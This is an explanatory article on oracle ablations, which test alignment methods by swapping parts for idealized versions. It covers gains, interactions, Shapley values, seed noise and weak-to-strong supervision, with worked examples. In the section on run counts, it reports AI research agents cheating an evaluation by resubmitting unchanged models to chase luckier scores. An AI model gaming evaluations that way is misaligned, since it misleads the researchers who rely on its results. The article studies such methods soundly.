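# Oracle Ablations: Replacing Parts of an Alignment Method with Idealized Versions to Find Out Why It Failed

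## What an oracle ablation is and which question it answers

An oracle ablation is an experiment for finding out why a machine-learning method gave a poor result. Researchers replace one part of the method with an idealized version, called the oracle, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the whole method again. Engineers have long done this, under various names, with systems that read text in photographs or answer spoken queries. It is especially useful in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. An alignment method usually has several learned parts, and a poor final score does not show which one caused the problem.

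Suppose a team wants a chatbot to admit when it does not know an answer. The team has people rate the chatbot's replies, trains a second model to predict those ratings, and then trains the chatbot to get high predicted ratings. Before the training, the chatbot admitted ignorance on 20% of the questions it could not answer. Afterwards, it does so on 23%. Perhaps rewarding such admissions does not teach a chatbot to recognise what it doesn't know, however carefully the team does it. Or perhaps the raters could not tell fluent wrong answers from right ones and gave both high marks, so the training did not reward what the team intended. Both explanations fit the result, but the team should drop the idea if the first is true and find better raters if the second is.

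A method has a concept failure if it fails even when the parts under test work perfectly, and an implementation failure if it works with idealized versions of those parts but fails with the ones the team built. The definitions refer only to the parts under test because a team rarely idealizes everything at once.

An alignment method can fail in any of several parts. It starts from data, and from labels that mark some of the data as, say, honest or harmful. Some methods also use features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a concept, such as a language or a person's name. Something then scores the model's behaviour. This may be a reward model, which developers train on human judgments to score new outputs automatically, or a judge, a person or model who reads an answer or an argument and gives a verdict. The training procedure uses those scores or labels to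 change the model, often by fine-tuning, which continues the training of an already capable model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Finally, somebody evaluates the result. The evaluation can also be at fault, since a method can work while the test misses the improvement.

### Perfecting a part instead of removing it

An oracle is an idealized stand-in for one part of a method, built with information that the real method would not have. For the chatbot, the oracle could be a set of raters who hold the answer key. The team could never rely on such raters in practice, because a team that already had the correct answer to everything users will ask would have little need for the chatbot. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a study of language models on financial questions, includes an oracle of this kind. The researchers ran several variants of a system on each question and counted the question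 as solved if at least one variant had solved it. Picking the right variant every time requires the correct answers, so they label the resulting score "nondeployable" and don't use it to train the component that actually picks the variant.

An oracle ablation, or swap for short, replaces one or more parts with oracles, keeps the rest fixed and measures the whole again. An ordinary ablation removes a part instead. Andrew Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, illustrate both with made-up numbers. A spam filter reaches 99.9% accuracy with all its clever features and 94% with none of them. Ng removes the features group by group, and the largest drop, from 98.9% to 95%, comes from removing the email text parser features. This ablation explains the gap in accuracy between a poor baseline and the current system. For a face recogniser that is right 85% of the time, Ng instead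 feeds in the correct output for each stage in turn. Perfect background removal raises accuracy to 85.1%, and adding perfect face detection raises it to 91%. These swaps explain the gap between the current system and a perfect one.

Removing a part and replacing it with an idealized version can give opposite impressions of that part. If a reward model is already nearly flawless, removing it wrecks the method, but perfecting it barely changes the results. The reward model would then look like the most important part in the first experiment and the part least worth further work in the second.

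The score with the oracle in place is the ceiling, which researchers intend as an upper bound on what improving that part can achieve. sysdesign-wiki's *Groundtruth upper-bound benchmark*, a page of engineering notes that calls the swap the inverse of an ablation, describes how Google used such a ceiling in October 2025. Ordinary voice search turns speech into text and then looks up documents for the text. Google's researchers kept the same look-up system but gave it human transcripts instead of automatic ones. On the wiki's reading, no speech recogniser could lift that design above its score with the human transcripts. The gap between that score and a perfect one comes from the look-up system and from the decision to convert speech to text at all, and it was part of Google's case for searching from the audio directly.

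A floor is the method's score when one part is replaced with a deliberately uninformed version, such as random features or ratings shuffled so that they no longer match the replies. Comparing the method's normal score with the floor shows how much the learned part adds. Suppose the chatbot admits ignorance 75% of the time when its raters have the answer key, 23% with the real raters, and 22% when the ratings are shuffled. The real raters' score is one point above the floor and 52 below the ceiling, so the idea behind the method looks sound, but the real ratings seem to add almost nothing. If the answer key had produced only 24%, better raters alone would not have fixed the method.

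The word "oracle" has other uses in AI. Activation oracles, the subject of *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), are models that describe in words what another model is computing. Their descriptions are often vague or wrong, so activation oracles are not idealized parts.

### Where the practice comes from

Researchers were estimating floors and ceilings on performance well before anyone applied them to alignment. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, evaluated programs that decide between the meanings of a word, such as a judge's sentence and a grammatical one. One program averaged 92% on twelve test words. For comparison, they scored a "straw man" that ignored the context and always picked the most common meaning. It averaged 70% on the same words, and on the word "issue" it beat the real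 program by 96% to 94%. They used the test set to find the most common meaning, so their floor had information that a working program would lack.

Gale and colleagues used the agreement between human judges as a ceiling. Julia Jorgensen, in dissertation research at Princeton, had asked nine people to sort sentences by the sense of a key word, and their agreement was only 68%. The straw man, which served as the floor, scored 75% on ambiguous words in a random sample. Because the ceiling was below the floor, the test could not show that any program was doing well. Gale and colleagues therefore asked five judges whether two uses of a word had the same sense, and on average a judge sided with the majority 96.8% of the time. This work did not replace any part of a program with an idealized version. The ceiling limits what a test can measure for any program, and it rose by nearly thirty points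 when the researchers gave the judges an easier task.

In machine-learning teaching, this swap is called "ceiling analysis". In the recorded lecture *Ceiling Analysis*, Ng describes a system that finds the text in a photograph, cuts it into characters and recognises each one. The system gets 72% of characters right. Someone then marks by hand where the text is in the test images, which simulates a perfect text finder and raises the score to 89%. Adding correct cuts between characters raises it to 90%, and giving the correct characters as well necessarily brings it to 100%. Improving text finding can therefore add up to 17 points, while improving character cutting can add only one more once text finding is perfect. Ng also tells a true story, with the details obscured, about two engineers who spent around 18 months on algorithms for removing the background from images. Their work produced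 a research paper but hardly improved the application they were working on.

Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* also describes a procedure that takes less work. A developer reads through the mistakes of a system that first locates a cat and then names its breed, and finds that 90 come from the locating step and 10 from the naming step. This works because a person can easily see when a box is in the wrong place. Much of what goes wrong inside an alignment method can't be seen this way, which is a good reason to run an oracle ablation.

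Ng's engineers want to know where to spend their time. Alignment researchers more often want to know whether to keep the idea, and for that question the closer precedent is the evaluation of social programmes. In *Evaluating Educational Programs* (1969), Suchman described a programme as two links. The programme should change an intermediate process, and that change should produce the desired effect. An obesity clinic, for example, should get its patients to lose weight, and the weight loss should reduce heart disease. If the patients don't lose weight, Suchman calls it program failure. If they lose weight but have as many heart attacks as before, he calls it theory failure. These correspond fairly well to implementation failure and concept failure. Suchman gave evaluators the job of testing the first link and left the second to basic research. A swap tests the second link directly by setting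 the intermediate step to its ideal value and observing the effect. A clinic can't do this to its patients, but a machine-learning team can often write in the correct labels by hand.

Carol Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), divided the chain into much smaller steps. A job-training scheme for young people works only if they hear about it, sign up, attend and learn something, if jobs then exist and employers hire them, and if they stay in those jobs. Weiss wanted evaluators to find out which of these assumptions broke down and where. With so many steps, she was not surprised that even the best schemes raised employment among participants by perhaps only 5 to 10 percent. The theorist Chen adds two possibilities that are easy to forget, that the treatment was too weak or that the measurement was too insensitive to pick up its effect.

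The distinction is open to abuse. In the Center for Justice Innovation interview *Carol Weiss, Professor of Educational Policy Emerita* (2008), Weiss said that people who favour a programme tend to explain away a null result by saying that the study was poor, the programme hadn't run long enough, or the staff weren't skilful, while opponents champion the result. Without further evidence, anyone who likes an idea can blame its failure on bad implementation. A good swap is one way to test that explanation.

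One objection to drawing the line so sharply is that a programme's failure to change the process it targeted already gives some reason to question its theory, as Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976) argue in *Evaluation Research*. One of their cases is a Florida county that set up coordinated care for people leaving state mental hospitals. Community agencies served 71.9% of its patients, against 91.7% in a comparison county with no coordination, and more of its patients returned to hospital (46.9% against 38.5%). On Suchman's diagram this is program failure, since the extra services never arrived. But the plan assumed that coordination would deliver services, and the results count against that assumption. Similarly, if the chatbot's method works with an answer key but team after team fails to find raters who come close to it, it becomes harder to defend the idea by blaming only the ratings.

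### Why a failed test does not locate the fault

This ambiguity arises in testing generally, and philosophers of science described it long before machine learning. Pierre Duhem observed in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on theories about the instruments, the materials and much else. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of these hypotheses is false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us." For example, Newton held that light consists of particles, and his system implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured it and found the reverse. Duhem said this result condemned Newton's system as a whole, but that physicists who cared to could probably have built another particle theory to fit the measurement.

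Duhem made this claim only for physics. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge, so it is called the Duhem–Quine thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example that shows the problem is practical. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the fault lay in Newton's theory.

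Gillies sets the argument out as a schema, which carries over easily. Let H be the idea behind an alignment method, let A₁ to Aₙ be the assumptions that each of its n parts works well enough, and let O be the good result:

If H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are all true, then O is true. O is false, so at least one of H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false.

An oracle makes one of the assumptions true by construction. If A₁ is "the ratings are correct" and the raters have the answer key, A₁ can no longer explain the failure. If the method fails again, the fault lies in H or in one of the assumptions from A₂ to Aₙ. If it now succeeds, the idea works with the other parts as they are, and only the ratings have changed. H would be the only possible explanation left if the method failed with oracles for every part, but few experiments get that far because a training procedure has no obvious perfect version. *Verify Claims,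 Not Scores* (2026), which runs such swaps on a financial agent, records a swap that recovers nothing as "unresolved", since a later part that ignores its input can hide the effect of the repair.

In an example from Ng's slides, a team trains a controller for a model helicopter in a simulator, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to minimise a cost such as the squared distance from where the helicopter should be. On the real helicopter, the controller flies much worse than a human pilot. If the simulator were accurate, the algorithm minimised the cost, and low cost meant good flying, the controller would fly well, so at least one of these is false. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is at fault. Otherwise, the team computes the cost of the human pilot's flying. If it is lower than the controller's, the algorithm failed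 to find a solution that evidently exists. If it is no lower, even though the human flies better, the cost does not measure good flying. The pilot serves as an oracle because the team assumes the pilot flies well and uses that flying to tell whether the algorithm or the cost is at fault.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer the seat of an illness from the state of the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. A team that can replace its labels or its reward model is somewhere between the doctor and the watchmaker. It can replace one part, but the other parts may have adapted to the old one, as when a later part has learned to compensate for an earlier part's mistakes. The team also has to assume that the oracle is as good as they believe. Even the human transcripts in Google's voice-search test only approximated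 perfect speech recognition, because human transcribers disagree with one another.

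## How to calculate and read the result of a swap

Take a detector that flags dishonest answers from a language model. People have labelled past answers as honest or dishonest, and the detector learns from those labels which features of the model's internal activity go with dishonesty. The labels are part A and the features are part B. The detector scores 62 on a 100-point test, and its developers want 90. They can idealize both parts for an experiment, because they have some answers whose honesty they know for certain and some features that they have verified by hand. They run every combination, with these invented results:

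| | Real features | Perfect features (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 62 | 66 |
| Perfect labels (A) | 64 | 88 |

### Gains, gaps and ceilings

The gain from a single swap is the score with that oracle minus the score without it, which is 64 − 62 = 2 points for the labels and 66 − 62 = 4 for the features. The all-oracle score, where every part under test is idealized, is 88. The remaining gap is the target minus the all-oracle score, or 90 − 88 = 2. Perfect labels and features together add 26 of the 28 points the detector needs to reach the target. The other two have to come from something the experiment didn't change, such as the training procedure.

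Developers rarely get a perfect part in practice, so they also need a way to express partial progress. The usual measure is the gap closed:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Suppose the team finds better labellers and better features, and the detector's score rises from the baseline of 62 to 75. This 13-point gain closes 50% of the gap (13/26) if the ceiling is the all-oracle score of 88, or 34% (13/38) if the ceiling is a perfect test score of 100.

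In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect 1 a method closed. They then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks and called the result "safety headroom closed". The geometric mean of 80% and 20% is 40%, and a method that leaves any benchmark at its baseline gets zero. The best methods closed 82% of the headroom for deception but only 26% for sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The 26% is hard to interpret alone, because a better method might close the other 74%, or much of it might be out of reach for a two-billion-parameter model and half an hour of training.

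In a separate experiment in the same study, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%, which gives some idea of how far a perfect score can be from anything achieved so far. If the released model is used as the ceiling instead, the agents' method closed 65/72 of the gap, or about 90%.

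The ceiling can also be the score of a model trained with ideal inputs, instead of a perfect score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses this ceiling, so a score of 1 means matching the same model trained on correct labels. A perfect score needs no measurement and is the same for every method, so it suits comparisons between methods. The model trained with ideal inputs is more useful for diagnosis, because imperfect inputs can't explain the distance between its score and a perfect one. But its score is a noisy experimental result, and a model trained with the real part can occasionally beat it.

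Either ratio becomes misleading when the ceiling is close to the baseline. If the developers had idealized only the labels, their ceiling would have been 64, and a one-point improvement would have closed half the gap. Giving the raw scores alongside the percentage is safer.

### When two parts fail together

The detector reaches 88 when both parts are perfect, but a team that tried only one oracle at a time would have seen 64 and 66. Neither part would have looked responsible for the 28-point shortfall, and the team might well have dropped the idea. Replacing one part helps little because the detector still either has features that barely track honesty or learns from wrong labels.

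The interaction measures how much the effect of fixing one part depends on whether the other is fixed too. Write v for the score, with the idealized parts in brackets:

interaction = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) = 88 − 64 − 66 + 62 = 20

If the two gains added up, the joint swap would give 62 + 2 + 4 = 68. It gives 88, which is 20 points more. Equivalently, perfect labels add 2 points with real features and 22 points with perfect features.

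Many teams idealize the parts one after another and keep the earlier oracles in place. Ng does this with the face recogniser, whose accuracy rises from 91% with perfect face detection to 95% when eye segmentation is also perfect, then to 96%, 97% and 100% as the remaining parts are idealized. Perfect eye segmentation adds four points when background removal and face detection are already perfect, but improving it first might add more or less. The order matters a great deal for the dishonesty detector. If the team idealizes the labels first, the labels add 2 points and the features add 24. If it idealizes the features first, the features add 4 points and the labels add 22.

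Ng acknowledges in *Machine Learning Yearning* that the order can matter. In a self-driving car that detects other cars, detects pedestrians and then plans a path, reversing the order of the two detectors might give "slightly different results", which Ng considers a good enough guide. That is reasonable when the interaction is small, but when it is large, Ng's procedure for individual mistakes can also lead to the wrong part. The developer corrects the first part's output, then the second's, and attributes the mistake to the last part if neither correction helps. Suppose the car drives badly because it missed both a car and a pedestrian, and missing either one would have spoiled the path. If the developer undoes the first correction before trying the second, neither correction helps, and the developer wrongly attributes the mistake to the path planner.

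Shapley values remove the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. They come from cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a part i in a set N of n parts:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other parts, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i, and the second is the gain from idealizing part i when the parts in S are already ideal. With two parts there are two orderings, so the value is (2 + 22)/2 = 12 for the labels and (4 + 24)/2 = 14 for the features, which add up to the full 26 points. In the two-part case, each value equals the part's single-swap gain plus half of the interaction.

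A Shapley value divides credit fairly among the parts, but it doesn't predict the gain from any particular repair. Perfecting the labels raises the score by 2 or 22 points, depending on the features, not by the labels' Shapley value of 12. With two or three parts, it is better to publish the full table of scores, because readers can calculate everything else from it.

The full table needs 2ⁿ combinations, which is 16 for four parts and 1,024 for ten. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran all 16 for AI agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a weak model in every module and put a stronger one into each possible subset. The stronger model isn't an oracle, but the arithmetic is the same. With more parts, the team can run fewer combinations by idealizing each part alone, then starting from the all-oracle version and putting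 each real part back alone. For ten parts, this takes 22 combinations, including the all-real and all-oracle versions. For the detector, putting the real labels back loses 22 points and putting the real features back loses 24, so the interaction is obvious.

The evidence on how common large interactions are is mixed. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) switched five components of an AI agent on and off in all 32 combinations. On a question-answering test with an eight-billion-parameter model, giving a tool-using agent a step to reflect on its work lowered its average score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten runs. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the same addition raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, though in a single run. Liu also found that many components hurt in one combination and helped in another. Yet a model that gave each component a fixed effect explained 87% of the variation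 in combinations left out of the fit, while a model that included interactions between pairs explained 75%. The pairwise model had 16 parameters to fit to 32 scores, so it probably fitted noise. Still, the result gives a team reason to measure an interaction before assuming it is large.

### Swaps in real modular systems

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, carried out this kind of experiment on a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for the things and activities in the picture. A language model, which can't see the picture, turns the words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker chooses one. To idealize a part, the researchers paid crowd workers to correct its output, then fed the corrections back into the system. When they fixed several parts, workers corrected each later part after the earlier corrections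 had gone through, because its input had changed. They tested 1,000 images, and the share with a satisfactory caption was:

| Parts corrected by people | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers expected that improving the visual detector would help most, but improving the reranker did. Nushi and colleagues describe the parts as entangled, meaning that one part's quality depends on another's output, and warn that fixing one of two entangled parts may do nothing unless the other is fixed too. They also found that some corrections made the result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed the word "computer", which the detector had listed by mistake. The language model gave a teddy bear in glasses a low probability and wrote a caption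 about a person instead. Over the whole test, correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, though a drop that small could be chance.

In the totals, though, the parts behaved almost independently. The three single gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain is 29.1, so interactions account for only 1.6 points. Interactions can cancel out in an average, because some images gain from a joint fix and others lose, so individual cases are worth checking too.

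In a driving system, how much a swap fixes can depend on where the replaced part comes in the sequence. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, searched a simulator for collisions in which only one module of the open-source driving system Pylot had made an error shortly before the crash. They then reran each collision, replacing that module's output with the correct one from the moment of its first error. Replacing perception, which detects surrounding objects, prevented 89.2% of the collisions attributed to it. The figure was 89.3% for prediction, which forecasts where those objects will move, and 100% for planning and control. Wang and colleagues explain that perception and prediction come early, so later modules can still make unsafe decisions even with perfect information.

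The two 100% figures are weaker evidence than they look. There is no single correct path or steering command, so the researchers used immediate braking as the "perfect" output for planning and control. Braking would probably also prevent many collisions caused by bad perception, so its success does not show that planning or control caused the collisions. Any oracle near the end of a pipeline has this problem, since it can override earlier mistakes. The evidence that planning or control was at fault therefore comes mainly from the separate error checks the researchers ran on each module.

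Wang and colleagues also excluded collisions in which more than one module had erred. When they tried two existing methods for finding collisions, 47 of 98 collisions from one and 190 of 265 from the other did not fit the single-module definition, typically because several modules had erred. The repair rates don't apply to those collisions, where an interaction would be most likely.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in three agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes. Its testing system, CanTest, replaces an agent's perception, memory, plan or decision with the expected output and lets the agent continue. The repair rates were 81–84% for memory, 84–86% for perception, 86–90% for planning and 95–97% for the final decision. If correcting any one of several errors would have rescued the run, CanTest attributes the failure to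 the earliest. This rule is sensible for choosing what to repair, but it is also a form of sequential credit, with errors ordered by time. If a run needs two errors corrected, neither correction alone rescues it, so the rule cannot attribute the failure to either error.

### How many runs a small gain needs

Training the same model twice with different random seeds, which set its starting weights and the order of its data, gives different scores, so a gain of two points may be due to the seed alone. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes checking for this by rerunning an unchanged recipe with new seeds and measuring how far the results spread. It reports that this spread was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the random choice of test questions.

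The usual error bar can therefore make a lucky run look significant. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, a model seemed to improve steadily as its training set grew, and the 95% interval for the improvement at one step excluded zero. The researchers then retrained the model at all four sizes with three new seeds, and the average results were practically identical across sizes.

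The number of runs a team needs depends on how large the gain is compared with the spread between seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

runs per version ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / gain)²

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each version, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. If the dishonesty detector's scores varied this much, its developers would need about 99 runs of each version to confirm the 2-point gain from perfect labels, but only a handful to confirm the 26-point gain from the joint swap.

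Interactions are noisier than single gains because they combine four scores instead of two. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 3 points and the team runs each combination three times. The standard error of a single gain is 3 × √(2/3), or about 2.4 points, and that of the interaction is 3 × √(4/3), or about 3.5 points. So the gains of 2 and 4 points could both be noise, but the 20-point interaction is clear. To measure an interaction as precisely as a single gain, the team needs to run four combinations instead of two, and run each one twice as many times.

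Single runs can also change the ranking of the versions. In Liu's first run, an agent with every component except memory scored 0.254, ahead of the complete agent's 0.210. Over ten seeds it averaged 0.170, slightly behind the complete agent's 0.177. Selecting the best of many runs also biases the score upward. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that their agents' best result is too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Of the 39 submissions they flagged as cheating, 26 were unchanged models that agents resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score. In an oracle ablation, the same bias appears if the team tunes one version more than the other. The ceiling will be too high if the team compares the best of twenty oracle runs with one run of the real version. It will probably be too low if the team has tuned the real version for months and runs the oracle version once.

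### What each outcome supports

Once the noise is under control, a team can find four main patterns. The example scores are again invented, with the same baseline of 62 and target of 90. A version that scores within about three points of the target counts as restored.

| Outcome | A alone | B alone | Both | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One swap restores the method | 87 | 63 | 88 | Implementation failure in A. The idea works with the real B and the existing training procedure. |
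| Only the joint swap restores it | 64 | 66 | 88 | Implementation failure in both parts. Improving one of them will show little until the other improves. |
| The all-oracle version still fails | 66 | 68 | 74 | Concept failure. Better parts help, but this design can't reach the target through A and B. |
| Nothing moves the score | 62 | 63 | 62 | Probably a bottleneck elsewhere, a test that misses the improvement, or an oracle that never reached the rest of the system. |

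The last row needs checking before anyone blames the idea. One useful check is the floor, which is the score with shuffled labels. If it is also 62, the detector is ignoring its labels, and perfect labels could not have helped.

Ng describes a case like the third row. A self-driving car detects other cars and pedestrians about as well as people do, and it plans a path as well as a person who has only the outputs of those two detectors. Yet it drives much worse than a person who can see the camera images. Ng concludes that the pipeline itself is flawed. The fix in the example is to add a component that detects lane markings, because the planner needed that information and never received it. So a concept failure may rule out only one design and not the broader idea of dividing driving into detection and planning.

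If the detector fails with perfect labels and features, it is unlikely to work with real ones, which are worse. The failure is strong evidence against the idea, given the training procedure, model and test that the team didn't change. It isn't conclusive, because better parts occasionally make a system worse, as in the captioning example. If the detector succeeds, the team knows that the idea can work, but not whether anyone can build labels and features that good.

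Some invented probabilities show how large the difference can be. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the idea is sound and, if it is, a 30% chance that someone can build good enough parts. The method then has a 15% chance of working in practice. Suppose also that the all-oracle version reaches the target 95% of the time if the idea is sound and 10% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a failure with oracles cuts the chance that the method will work from 15% to under 2%. A success raises it only to 27%, because even if the idea is sound, the chance that someone can build good enough parts is still 30%.

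When a swap succeeds, the team can test how much the result depends on a perfect oracle by making the oracle worse on purpose. Nushi and colleagues suggest feeding back only some of the human corrections, since nobody can build a flawless component. The dishonesty detector's developers could flip 5%, 10% and 20% of the perfect labels and plot the detector's score at each level. If it still scored 85 with 20% of the labels wrong, ordinary human labellers might be good enough. If it fell to 70 with 5% wrong, the method would need more accurate labels than the team could probably get.

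## Ground-truth labels in place of a weak supervisor's labels

In weak-to-strong training, researchers deliberately train a large model on imperfect labels from a smaller, less capable one. They then train another copy of the large model on correct labels and use its score as the ceiling. Every such experiment therefore contains an oracle ablation of the labels.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed the set-up at OpenAI to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Training on human ratings works only as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad, and they could not reliably check a million lines of complicated code. Burns and colleagues used a small model as a stand-in for the human and a large one as a stand-in for the superhuman system:

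1. They fine-tune the small model on correct labels. Its test score is the weak performance. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and its answers are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels. Its test score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its test score is the strong ceiling.

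The student could learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because pretraining on a huge amount of text should already have given a large model a good representation of, say, whether code does what a user asked. The labels would then only need to indicate which concept the researchers want. On this view, the ceiling corresponds to "everything the strong model knows."

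### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise the three scores in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

PGR is the gap-closed ratio with the supervisor's score as the baseline, so a student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how often reward models agreed with people on HelpSteer3, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the better one. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the human labels scored 74.03%. An eight-billion-parameter Llama student scored 75.74% when trained on the small model's labels and 79.34% when trained on human labels. The PGR is (75.74 − 74.03) / (79.34 − 74.03) = 1.71 / 5.31, or about 0.32. The student recovered about a third of the gap, and the weak labels account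 for the remaining 3.6 points.

In the original experiments, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a training term that encourages the student to make confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. On reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align chatbots, their methods still left much of the gap open. They concluded that training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They also warned that their set-up may be too easy. Future models will probably be much better at imitating people than GPT-4 was at imitating GPT-2, so they could be more likely to copy their supervisors. The pretraining text also already contained plenty of human-level answers, whereas superhuman answers may be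 harder to draw out.

PGR can also look high when the student has learned almost nothing from the weak labels, because its baseline is the supervisor's score and a large model may beat its supervisor before any fine-tuning. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also reports the student's score before fine-tuning, averaged over five multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. A one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 43.1% as the supervisor. A 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before fine-tuning, 74.7% after fine-tuning on weak labels, and 81.2% after fine-tuning on correct ones. Its PGR is 0.83, but it would have had a PGR of 0.81 without any fine-tuning. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead use the student's score before fine-tuning as the baseline, and by that measure the weak labels recovered only 12% of the gain from correct labels.

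### When better labels are the answer

In that example, correct labels added 7.4 points and weak labels added 0.9, so label quality looks like the problem. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this by improving the labels without changing the student or its training recipe. Using a different test with known answers, they trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each of its answers was right. They then kept only the weak labels that the network rated most reliable. The student's score rose from 74.7% to 80.9%, almost the ceiling. Across eight pairings of supervisor and student, training on the filtered labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels in five, better in one and worse in two. The filter also tends to keep easier questions, which may be better for learning, so removing errors may not explain the whole gain. Even so,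 selecting better among the same supervisor's labels recovered nearly all of the missing points in the example.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the same student with two different supervisors, which comes close to the test of deliberately degraded labels described in the previous section. The task was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the student was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

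| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the source | Accuracy of the student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.91% | 65.89% | 0.04 |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | 78.92% | 80.85% | 0.18 |
| Ground truth | 100% by definition | 89.91% | 1 |

The student's score follows the quality of its labels closely. When the supervisor improved by 14 points, the student improved by 15. Lang and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which questions the student could already answer, and used the student's own answers to label those questions. This raised the PGR to 0.15 with the GPT-2 supervisor and 0.41 with the larger one. The student with the GPT-2 supervisor still stayed 21 points below its ceiling, which is a large implementation failure in the labels.

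The ceiling is informative here because pretraining lets the large model learn the task well from correct labels. In the theoretical model of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a large model that starts from random weights learns nothing useful even from correct labels and does worse than its weak supervisor. A team that finds a ceiling this low has to examine the student or its training before the labels.

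### When correct labels do not help enough

Le and colleagues tested whether a student that does well on its own dataset also does well on others. They used three datasets of preferences for helpful replies and three for harmless ones. They trained a student on one dataset and tested it, without further training, on the other two in the same group. The Llama student that scored 75.74% on HelpSteer3 scored 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, not much above the 50% it would get by guessing.

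A PGR calculated on HelpSteer3 cannot reveal this problem. Le and colleagues therefore defined a gap on the target dataset, T, for a student trained on the source dataset, S. It is the score of a large model trained on correct labels from T, minus the score of the student, with both tested on T:

gap = score(correct labels from T) − score(weak labels from S)

They then brought in a third model, which is the large model trained on correct labels from S. Adding and subtracting its score on T splits the gap into two parts:

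gap = [score(correct labels from T) − score(correct labels from S)] + [score(correct labels from S) − score(weak labels from S)]

The left-hand part is the gold-transfer gap, the loss from training on one dataset and testing on another when every label is correct ("gold" labels are those researchers take as correct). The right-hand part is the weak-supervision gap, the further loss from using weak labels for the same source data.

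For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the three scores are 72.64, 60.98 and 54.42. The gap is 18.22 points, of which 11.66 are gold transfer and 6.56 are weak supervision. Le and colleagues repeated this for two families of models, and averaged over all the combinations of source and target they got:

| Training method | Total gap | Gold-transfer gap | Weak-supervision gap |
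|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |
| Confidence term | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| Plain weak labels | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| SEAM | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |

ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' own method, penalises the student when its internal representations drift too far from the pretrained model's. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for and against each reply, guided by principles, and the weak model makes the final choice.

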